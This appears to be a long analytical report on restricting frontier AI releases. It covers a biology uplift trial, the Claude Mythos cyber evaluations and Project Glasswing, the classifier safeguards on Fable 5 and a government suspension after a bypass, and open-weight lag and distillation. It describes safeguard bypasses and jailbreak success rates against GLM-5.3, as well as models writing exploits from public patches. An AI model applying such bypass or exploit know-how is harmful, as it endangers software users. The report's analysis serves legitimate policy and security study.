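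The experiment left out steps a real attacker would have to take, such as obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and combining the steps into one project. It also left out advantages an attacker might have, including more practice with AI, better software and more than eight weeks to work. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst case. One of their two named funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers. The Forum had a seat on the advisory board but no authority over the experiment's design.

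The trial's participants could use o3 without safety classifiers, and o3 did better than the retrained gpt-oss on most of OpenAI's own biology tests. If o3 and its rivals gave novices only modest help, gpt-oss probably didn't give them much more that summer.

### What developers have concluded since

Developers have nevertheless become more cautious about biology. Anthropic put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks on its own, as having High capability in biology in July, and did the same with GPT-5 in August. Both companies said they could no longer rule out that their models could help a novice make a weapon, though neither claimed to have proved it.

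The novices in Boston used some of these same models. They had Opus 4 from the first day and GPT-5 for about the last two weeks. The models made no clear difference in the laboratory, but that result is consistent with the companies' decision to restrict them. The companies acted because they couldn't rule out a serious effect, and a trial with nine successes couldn't rule one out either.

If the companies had waited for a trial like this one to prove the danger, they would have restricted nothing. OpenAI's researchers expected the problem to reach open models fairly soon. They wrote in 2025 that even small open models might cross the High threshold if progress continued at the same pace, and that releasing them safely would then require new methods.

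### Judging the next model

A bigger trial would help, but by the usual formula it would need about 430 people in each group, more than five times as many as in Boston, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 5% to 10%. Researchers would also need to work quickly, because OpenAI released GPT-5 while the Boston trial was still running, and the results came out six months after the last session. Such trials will nearly always test models older than the one a company is deciding whether to release.

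Evidence from earlier releases is most useful when the new model is only slightly better. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative made a similar point to Nolan about gradual release, which he thought worked best with frequent releases and minor changes between them. A company whose new model is much better than its last can't rely much on the good behaviour of its previous customers.

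The past cases suggest looking at how much work remains for an attacker after using the model. Someone with a fake news article still has to find readers and persuade them, and GPT-2 caused little visible trouble. A novice with a good laboratory plan still has weeks of difficult work ahead, and most of the novices in Boston failed. A fake sexual picture needs almost no further work, because it can hurt its victim as soon as somebody shares it, and such pictures quickly caused a large amount of harm.

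The pattern in these three cases is a reason to worry more about software than about text. A person can use a working program for breaking into a computer without a laboratory and without understanding how the program works. But three cases are too few to prove a rule, and a model that could watch someone through a video camera and guide their hands would shorten laboratory work too.

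## The restricted release of Claude Mythos

The biggest dispute so far over whether a model's hacking ability justifies restricting its release began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic said it did not plan to make the model generally available, and gave about 50 organisations access through Project Glasswing. Nine weeks later it began selling a closely related model to everyone. Three days after that, it switched the new model off in response to an order from the American government.

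### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic reported that in a few weeks Mythos Preview had found thousands of flaws unknown to the makers of the software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company described three examples that the makers had already repaired. The first was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. The second was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to play video. Automated tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without detecting the problem. The third was a group of flaws in Linux that together could give an ordinary user complete control of a machine.

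For many of the flaws that had not yet been fixed, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, which is a short code computed from the document describing the flaw. Anyone who later sees the document can recompute the code and confirm that Anthropic had written the document by April, but nobody could use the hashes to check the discoveries at the time.

Anthropic wanted to give defenders a head start, and it also wanted time to build safeguards that would block the model's most dangerous answers. It planned to try the safeguards first on a less capable model, and said it hoped to eventually make models like Mythos widely available. So it made working safeguards a condition for general release, but it didn't say how outsiders would know when it had met that condition.

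Participants shared up to $100 million of free use, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic also gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software. Anthropic sells the model, so it gains if people believe the model is the best. Participants had commercial interests too. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic.

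### The simulated network

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that evaluates advanced models but doesn't sell them, tested Mythos Preview in April. It used a *cyber range*, a network of practice computers on which a model can attempt a complete attack. This range, called The Last Ones, imitates a company's network. The full attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours.

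According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model was the first to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of its ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. AISI also gave it expert-level puzzles that each test a narrower skill. No model could solve these before April 2025, and Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

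The practice network was an easier target than many real ones. Nobody was defending it, it lacked common security tools, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI also started the model inside the network, so the test didn't measure whether it could break in. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack a small, weakly defended company network by itself once someone had given it access, but couldn't say how it would do against a well-defended one. The model also failed on a second practice network, built around industrial equipment. It got stuck among the ordinary computers there, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems.

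In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the company network in six of ten attempts and the industrial range in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the company network in three of ten, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos on various tests and that no catastrophe had followed its launch.

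Some of those comparisons tested a weaker version of Mythos than the one Glasswing participants had. Epoch AI, a research group that measures progress in AI, reported in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) that several early tests used an unfinished version about as good as GPT-5.5, while participants had a much stronger one from 7 April. The Decoder also reported that the partners had the version AISI tested in May.

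Even so, ten attempts is a small sample. If two models each had a 45% chance of finishing the range on each attempt, their scores out of ten would differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. The gap between three successes and six is weak evidence of improvement by itself. The newer version's success on the industrial range and the other tests that Epoch AI collected make a real improvement more likely.

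### Eight cheap models and one flaw

AISLE, a company that uses AI to find and repair software flaws, published the test that sceptics cited most. Its founder, Fort, described in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* how he gave eight inexpensive models some code from FreeBSD, another operating system. The code contained one of the flaws Anthropic had featured, a 17-year-old bug that could give a stranger complete control of a machine.

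All eight models recognised it. The smallest was OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which uses 3.6 billion parameters for each token and cost $0.11 per million tokens. DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion parameters in total, and Google has not released the weights of Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, so it isn't quite right to describe the eight as small open models, as people often do.

The main objection to the test is that AISLE had already picked out the faulty function and explained what it was for, so the eight models didn't have to find it themselves. Fort acknowledged that his test didn't show that open models could find and exploit the flaw unaided, but he argued that a well-designed search system could choose which code to examine. Only gpt-oss-120b fully reconstructed the subtler OpenBSD flaw, and one of the models that had done well on FreeBSD labelled the code safe.

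Another objection came from a reader, who gave gpt-oss-20b the repaired FreeBSD code and found that it still reported a flaw. Fort then tested six models on the repaired code, three times each. In 12 of the 18 runs, the model reported a flaw that wasn't there. The larger gpt-oss-120b was right every time, and three of the others were wrong every time.

The false-alarm rate may well be lower for ordinary code than for code that someone has just repaired. But because most code is sound, false alarms can far outnumber real warnings even at a low rate, as with OpenAI's detector for GPT-2's text. In a program with 10,000 functions, ten of them flawed, a 5% rate would produce about 500 false alarms.

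Fort took the false alarms as support for his main conclusion, that the system around a model matters more than the model itself because the system narrows the search and checks the results. AISLE's business is building such systems, and Anthropic's is selling the model it credits with the discoveries.

The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that Vidoc Security, another security company, tried better models with a freely available coding tool. Claude Opus 4.6, which anyone could pay to use, reproduced the OpenBSD finding in all three attempts, while GPT-5.4 missed it every time. So an older model, given enough help, could find at least one of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

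### Finding a flaw and using it

Epoch AI distinguishes between finding a flaw and writing an *exploit*, a program that uses the flaw to do something the computer's owner would not allow. People often confuse these two skills, but an attacker needs both.

Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at writing exploits. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of which measured this skill, and estimated that Mythos was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: three to 13 months) and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (one to five months). In Anthropic's own comparison, Mythos turned a set of flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 working attacks, while the company's previous flagship model produced two. Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* repeats this result.

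The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws published by 21 notable organisations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Glasswing also brought a great deal of money, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6, but this comparison doesn't account for how much effort went into each search.

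The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had the opposite experience. They had already checked their code with several AI tools, and Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Their lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better than the earlier tools. Since curl is among the most thoroughly checked programs in the world, there may have been little left to find.

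If Mythos was far ahead at writing exploits but only somewhat ahead at finding flaws, the case for restricting it is stronger. Fort himself notes that many defenders need to find and repair flaws far more often than they need a complete exploit. Keeping Mythos from the public would then have withheld much more from attackers than from defenders, who could use other models to find flaws. Defenders would still have lost something, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real. Epoch AI thinks this partly explains why Mythos raised so few false alarms.

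It also makes Glasswing look less dependent on Mythos. A company that spent $100 million searching important software with older models might have done much of the same good without having a new model to restrict.

### What the partners found and repaired

On 22 May, Anthropic reported that the partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, had found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. Its staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers.

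Outsiders couldn't check the total of 10,000. Anthropic said that publishing details of unrepaired flaws would help attackers, and that researchers usually keep a discovery private for up to 90 days. It gave fuller figures for a separate search of more than 1,000 open-source projects. The repairs described below are only from that search.

| Open-source search, by 22 May 2026 | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
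| Flaws of any severity, by the model's own estimate | 23,019 |
| High or critical, by the model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Of these, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Checked and real | 1,587 |
| Checked, real, and high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Reported and patched | 75 |

Six outside security firms did most of the checking. The 530 reported flaws include some that nobody had checked, because certain maintainers asked to see the raw reports.

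Bruce Schneier complained in April that Anthropic did not give a false-alarm rate. These figures partly fill that gap, since 165 of the 1,752 checked reports, or about 9%, were false. That rate would be too low if the reviewers had begun with the most convincing reports. The figures also justify his distrust of Anthropic's first sample. In April, Anthropic reported that reviewers agreed with the model about severity in 89% of 198 cases. In the larger group, reviewers kept the high or critical rating for only 69% of the real flaws. The two measures aren't identical, but Mythos seems to overrate severity more often than the first sample suggested.

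By June, Schneier was less patient. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), on Schneier on Security, he calls Glasswing "a fantastic PR move", finds it strange that almost none of the flaws had a patch, and objects to being asked to trust figures without details. He also says outright that Mythos is no better than other models at finding flaws, which goes too far because the missing details could just as easily have proved him wrong.

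The small number of patches has ordinary explanations. Most of the usual 90 days had yet to pass, and Anthropic may have missed repairs that maintainers made without announcing them. Maintainers of open-source software are often volunteers. They took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies repairing their own code went faster, fixing more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, which was generally available.

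People also have to install a patch before it protects them. Anthropic found that Mythos needed only 31 minutes to write an exploit for a Windows flaw that was already public, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. An attacker with such a model could threaten anyone who puts off an update by a day. A head start does little to help defenders if nobody has time to act on the reports they collect.

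Schneier also worried about software that few people know well, such as the programs in medical devices and regional banks. Mythos is probably weaker there, because its training included less of that code, but an attacker who knows the field could make up for this. He wanted more specialists to have access, and he didn't think a private company should decide alone whose systems get protected first. Even so, he took Anthropic's decision to hold the model back as "evidence of seriousness".

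### A shortage of chips

Anthropic accidentally made public a draft blog post about Mythos before announcing the model. In passages quoted by The Information, Anthropic called the model "very expensive" to serve and said it would have to become "much more efficient before any general release". Several people with knowledge of the matter later told the Financial Times that Anthropic was holding Mythos back until it had enough computing capacity, The Decoder noted in April.

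Anthropic said it had restricted the model purely for safety. Lee (2026), in *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI*, wrote in May that suspicion about this claim was growing, partly because Anthropic's services had become known as unreliable. The claim that safety was the only reason is hard to reconcile with the draft, in which Anthropic itself wrote that the cost of running Mythos ruled out a general release for the time being. Few people would therefore have had the model in April even if it had been useless for hacking.

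Later events also fit a chip shortage. According to Michael Parekh's newsletter, Anthropic arranged in May to use all the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis. The general release followed about a month later. The new model cost $10 per million input tokens instead of $25, which suggests that Anthropic had made it cheaper to run, though prices don't always follow costs. maxrave.dev's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5, bringing a Mythos-class model to general use* reports that Anthropic at first included the model in some subscriptions only until 22 June, unless capacity allowed longer, so chips were apparently still scarce.

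However, a chip shortage can't explain why Anthropic launched its new model under two names in June. Claude Fable 5 had strict safeguards and went to everybody, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group. Both use the same underlying model, and Fortune (2026) gave the same price for both, so they should need about the same number of chips per answer. By June, then, Anthropic had some reason besides chips for limiting who could use the model for hacking.

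This doesn't prove what Anthropic's executives were thinking in April, when fear of misuse and a lack of chips were both reasons to keep the release small. Either reason might have been enough on its own.

### Fable 5 goes on sale

Fable 5 relies heavily on *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that detect dangerous requests and answers. When a classifier flags a request about hacking, dangerous biology or chemistry, or distillation, Fable passes it to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also limited Fable's help with building rival models.

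A programmer checking her own code for flaws may type the same words as an attacker checking someone else's, so Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably innocent. It accepted that this would annoy customers. It reported that at least 95% of sessions ran without any handover to Opus.

Before the launch, Anthropic had the American government, AISI and private testers attack the safeguards for thousands of hours in total. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic warned that people would find narrower jailbreaks and would probably find a universal one eventually.

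### The order of 12 June

At 5:21 on the afternoon of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a government directive barring all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It covered people inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone, Kahn reported that night in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive.

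The government did not publish the order or its reasons. According to the Miami Herald, an administration official told reporters that the department had acted after another company claimed to have bypassed the model's safeguards. Anthropic later identified the company as Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells access to its models.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon's researchers got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and every model it tried could produce the demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work. It had already objected in its *Statement on the US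 government directive to suspend access* (2026) that no developer could release a new model if a narrow bypass justified a recall.

This resembles AISLE's argument from April that other models can do the same thing. Anthropic was describing what one trick had got out of Fable, while AISLE was arguing about what Mythos could do without Fable's safeguards, so Anthropic wasn't contradicting itself. But Anthropic was now asking the government to judge its model by how much danger the model added beyond existing ones, a standard critics had been asking Anthropic to use for two months.

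If Anthropic's tests were sound, the order did little for security. But nearly all the published detail comes from Anthropic, and the government may have known something it didn't disclose. White House officials suggested that the company's leaders had been too casual about legitimate security concerns, according to Stratechery. Ben Thompson, who wrote that account, thought it was beside the point whether Mythos was powerful enough to justify the order, because a later model would be.

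The legal basis was also unclear. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies a 2018 export law as the most likely one. The Commerce Department often uses that law to send private letters restricting sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, but a ban covering every foreigner in the world had no precedent. It was also unclear why the department had chosen Anthropic. The Department of War had labelled the company a supply chain risk in February, so some people suspected the government was targeting it. But the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

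### The return

On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Four days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that neither Mythos 5 nor Fable 5 needed an export licence any more. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter and counts 18 days from the first order. Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide on 1 July. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the settlement as a fragile truce.

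Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique from Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It admitted that the classifier would also block more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so the settlement left customers with a slightly worse product. According to Anthropic, government testers agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extremely strong.

Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, staff to help with testing, and quick warnings about serious bypasses. It began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for how serious a bypass is. The draft uses four criteria: how far the bypass takes someone beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others can find it. The June bypass would score low on the first criterion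 if Anthropic's tests were right, since weaker models could do the same.

### A release after nine weeks

Thompson asked why Anthropic would release Fable at all if Mythos was so dangerous. Part of the answer is that Anthropic lifted only one of the two restrictions it had imposed in April. The restriction on using this class of model for most work, such as writing, research and ordinary programming, lasted nine weeks. The restriction on advanced hacking remained, and in October security professionals still had to apply for access to Mythos 5.1 with fewer safeguards. The release of Fable is therefore poor evidence that Anthropic had invented the danger or stopped believing in it.

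It is also what Anthropic had said it would do once it had adequate safeguards. The timing is harder to defend. On 22 May, Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. It released Fable 18 days later. Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on the problem in the month before launch, so they may have made very fast progress. Its standard may also have been lower than its wording implied. Outsiders can't tell, because Anthropic hadn't published a standard to compare with the test results.

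The repairs probably weren't finished either. On 22 May, 455 of the 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers had no known patch, and Anthropic had confirmed another 827 that it hadn't reported yet. At an average of two weeks per patch, maintainers may have fixed many of the reported flaws before 9 June, but some maintainers were already asking Anthropic to report new ones more slowly. Any remaining backlog matters less if Fable's safeguards hold, because people can't easily use Fable to find or exploit the flaws, but software with unrepaired flaws is exposed if the safeguards fail. The safety of the June release therefore depended heavily on the new classifiers, as well as on the head start that Anthropic had emphasised in April.

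The nine weeks still gave large software makers time to fix hundreds of flaws and Anthropic time to build the classifiers, but researchers and businesses with no interest in hacking went without a better model. If Anthropic had too few chips to serve Mythos to the public in April anyway, those users lost little because of the restriction, which makes the decision easier to justify. Anthropic would also have given up few sales, so the decision would be weak evidence that the company will put safety first when doing so is expensive.

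## How long a restriction keeps a capability from others

Restricting a model like Mythos protects very little once anyone can download another model with the same hacking skill, and Anthropic could not control when another developer would publish one. How long a restriction remains useful therefore depends largely on the open-weight lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. Two students took about six months to copy GPT-2 in 2019. Most estimates of the lag for 2026 models fall between three and seven months.

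### Measuring the lag

In July 2026, AISI published its first estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. AISI looked for closed models with similar results and counted the months between the releases. It put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

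The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill such as breaking encryption or working out what a program does without its source code. The easiest suited a technical person with little security experience, and the hardest normally needed a security specialist with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

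The higher figure comes from long attacks, mainly on The Last Ones, the 32-step practice network AISI had used to test Mythos. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 but then stalled, so it got only about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been among the best models at hacking even when it was new.

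A long attack magnifies small differences in reliability. Suppose one model gets each step right 99% of the time and another 95%. If a single mistake ends the attack, the first model will finish all 32 steps in about 72% of its attempts and the second in about 19%. Real models can retry a failed step, but they can also lose track of a plan. The security company Irregular reached a similar view after testing a later open-weight model. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* attributes the remaining gap less to basic knowledge than to keeping a long operation going through setbacks. AISI couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or couldn't sustain the plan. AISI also treats the longer lag as weaker evidence because it has far fewer practice networks than short tasks.

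Moonshot's Kimi K3, released that July, did better on The Last Ones. UK AISI tested it jointly with CAISI, the American government's centre for evaluating AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 on average and finished the whole attack once in ten attempts. Opus 4.6, released in February, had averaged 16 steps, so Kimi K3 was roughly five months behind on this test. It was much further behind at turning known flaws in the Chrome browser into exploits. The best American models achieved the most serious kind of exploit in 20 of 41 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. A single estimate of the lag in hacking can therefore hide large differences between skills.

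Epoch AI also measures general ability with an index that combines many tests. Its estimates, from *Open-weight models*, appear below with AISI's.

| Estimate | Ability measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| AISI, most of 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

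These figures do not establish a steady trend. AISI found that the lag in hacking was shrinking, while Epoch AI found that the general lag was growing slightly. Epoch AI's October estimate for hacking is at the long end of AISI's range. The two organisations use different tests, and one strong open-weight release can change the estimated lag.

The choice of tests also matters because developers can prepare for public ones. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public and private tests and concludes that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also warns that testing an open-weight model through an outside host can overstate the gap, because the host may serve a degraded version.

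A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in capability when progress is fast. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found in June that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, released 3.4 months earlier, but by then the best closed model scored well above both. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Lyptus Research estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete had been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, and that open models were also about 5.7 months behind. If both figures are right, the best open model can handle hacking tasks about half as long as the best closed one can.

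### Mythos and GLM-5.3

In June 2026, Andrew Strait of AISI said that open models might be only five to seven months behind the leading ones (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*). On that estimate, an open-weight equivalent of Mythos might appear between September and November.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August but held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, because it considered the model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). So a developer committed to publishing weights also thought a short restriction was worthwhile.

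Anthropic's researchers judged a month later that models comparable to Mythos "have now arrived". In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. If they are right about the model's ability, open-weight models lagged Mythos by less than five months.

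Epoch AI rates GLM-5.3 lower than Anthropic does. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts it level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Counting back from August gives January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos. Anthropic sells a competing product, so it gains if customers think GLM-5.3 is unsafe, but it gains little from telling them that a free model has abilities similar to its own model's.

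The disagreement matters less than it seems for deciding how long to restrict a model, because an open-weight model may become capable of serious damage before it matches the restricted model on an index. Epoch AI's own researchers later used GLM-5.3 to build working attacks on Firefox, so whatever its exact rank, it could already do some of what Anthropic had feared from Mythos.

### Routes around a restriction

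A capability most commonly spreads when another developer trains a model that has it. Developers use broadly similar methods, and restricting one firm's model does not stop another firm from training its own. At the end of 2025, every model with a published result scored zero on a set of long hacking scenarios that Irregular uses. Closed models began to solve some of them in early 2026, and Kimi K3 did so that summer. Announcing a restricted model may even speed up the spread, since competitors learn that the capability is achievable.

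Another closed developer can also release an equivalent. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos, and by August four closed models on public sale had completed The Last Ones. The government testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer couldn't simply buy the same performance. A rival's closed release therefore spreads the ability less than published weights do, but criminals can now try to bypass several sets of safeguards and need to succeed with only one.

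Leaks can reduce the lag to almost nothing. Meta's restriction on the LLaMA weights lasted about a week, until someone posted a link to the files on the forum 4chan in March 2023. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people had already passed them on. Anthropic's partners never received the weights of Mythos, so they couldn't leak them, though theft of the weights would undo the restriction just as completely.

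In the same month, researchers at Stanford copied some of the behaviour of one of OpenAI's closed models for less than $600. They used it to generate 52,000 examples, then fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA model on them. The result, called Alpaca, followed instructions much as OpenAI's model did but was far from equal to it in knowledge. Training one model on another's outputs, known as distillation, transfers some abilities better than others, which is one reason people disagree about how much of the Chinese developers' progress it explains.

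### The dispute over distillation

Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. A White House memorandum of 23 April made a broader accusation against foreign developers, and said that models built by unauthorised distillation could look comparable to the originals "on select benchmarks" at a fraction of the cost, but did not match their full performance. In July, the President's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable, and of having access to advanced Nvidia chips covered by American export controls.

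The published evidence is uneven. Anthropic gave numbers and named companies, but it relied on its own account records, and outsiders can't check how it identified those companies. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* repeats Kratsios's accusation without citing proof or a reply from Moonshot. The dates make it somewhat doubtful that Fable played a large role. Fable was on sale for three days in June before Anthropic switched it off, and it returned on 1 July. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, so it had at most about 18 days of public access to Fable. That might be enough time to collect examples for a last round of fine-tuning, but not enough to explain most of what Kimi K3 can do.

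DeepSeek had answered an earlier version of the charge in 2025, during *Nature*'s peer review of its R1 paper. It said R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but accepted that web pages in its training data could contain text those models had written. DeepSeek did not deny that some output from American models had reached its own, and its answer does not cover what it or anyone else did in 2026.

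The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain why Moonshot's Kimi K3 was good in general but poor at exploits. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced requests about hacking, so anyone training a model on Claude's answers would get plenty about programming and little about exploits. But Kimi K3 could show the same pattern if Moonshot had simply put less effort into hacking. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 arrived a month later with much stronger exploit skills, although Anthropic and OpenAI were still blocking such requests, so the blocking didn't stop Z.ai for long, even if it slowed Moonshot.

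Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, disputes the memorandum's claim that distilled models are always inferior. He says this was true a few months earlier but no longer held consistently, citing GLM-5.1's hacking ability as an example. A developer can distil part of a model's ability and then improve on it with its own training, so proof that a model was distilled wouldn't show that it must stay behind the original.

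Ronacher's charge of unfairness applies here too, since the companies that complain of being copied trained their own models on other people's work. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The charge is a fair reply to a company that wants sympathy, but a copy without working safeguards is just as dangerous even if the company that made the original also took others' work.

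How long a restriction keeps competitors behind depends partly on how much they rely on distillation. If they rely on it heavily, limiting access to a model will lengthen their lag, and lags measured for publicly sold models will underestimate how long a restricted one stays ahead. Limiting access will hardly slow competitors that mostly develop their models independently. The quick arrival of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is some evidence that competitors can get close without general access to the leading model, since Anthropic never put Mythos Preview on public sale. But Z.ai could still have learned from weaker American models, so this doesn't show that distillation was unimportant.

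### A break-even calculation

To decide whether a restriction is worthwhile, a firm or government needs to estimate the harm it avoids each month, the benefit that users lose each month, the length of the lag, and the share of later harm that defenders can prevent by using the time. The net gain is then:

(monthly harm avoided − monthly benefit lost) × months of lag + share of later harm prevented × later harm

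All the numbers that follow are invented. Suppose that releasing a model would add $30 million a month in damage from break-ins, and that withholding it would cost researchers and businesses $40 million a month in lost benefits. An equivalent open-weight model will appear after five months. Unless defenders have prepared by then, the damage will be $30 million a month whatever the firm does, or $360 million over the following year.

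| | Fast patching | Slow patching |
|---|---|---|
| Harm avoided during the five months | $150 million | $150 million |
| Benefit lost during the five months | $200 million | $200 million |
| Share of later harm that defenders prevent | 40% | 5% |
| Later harm prevented | $144 million | $18 million |
| Net result | Gain of $94 million | Loss of $32 million |

The restriction is worthwhile only if defenders patch quickly enough. It breaks even if they prevent about 14% of the later harm ($50 million out of $360 million). That share should count only harm prevented by repairs that defenders couldn't have made in time after an immediate release, because they would have used a public model to find flaws too. The calculation also assumes that damage doesn't fade by itself. If it would end a year after any release, the restriction would postpone the $150 million rather than avoid it.

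If the benefit lost were $20 million a month instead of $40 million, the restriction would gain $50 million even if nobody patched anything. A firm can reduce the loss by withholding only a model's dangerous abilities, as Anthropic did when it sold Fable with its hacking help blocked. But some of the remaining loss falls on defenders. When AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July, American models' safeguards hindered the company's response, and it used GLM-5.2 on its own machines to examine more than 17,000 log entries, according to Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026).

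The real monthly harm is the hardest figure to estimate. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits his earlier claim that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos's weights had become public in April. He had pointed out that GLM-5.3 was available for over a month with little public sign of disaster. After a wave of serious software flaws came to light in October, he largely stood by the claim but doubted that "fine" was the right word. His comparison is also weakened because defenders had been using Mythos for nearly five months by the time GLM-5.3 came out. The quiet September may partly reflect their repairs, so it doesn't show what would have happened in April without them.

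### Fast and slow repairs

Web browsers are among the easiest software to repair because they update themselves, and Firefox and Chrome now do so every week. Even this may be too slow, because Mozilla publishes the code of its security fixes before the finished update reaches users. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could work out the flaws from that code. It did so for all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each resulting attack was a web page that would have let the attacker read files on the computer of anyone who opened it, even if they clicked on nothing. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the quickest took 12 hours to develop.

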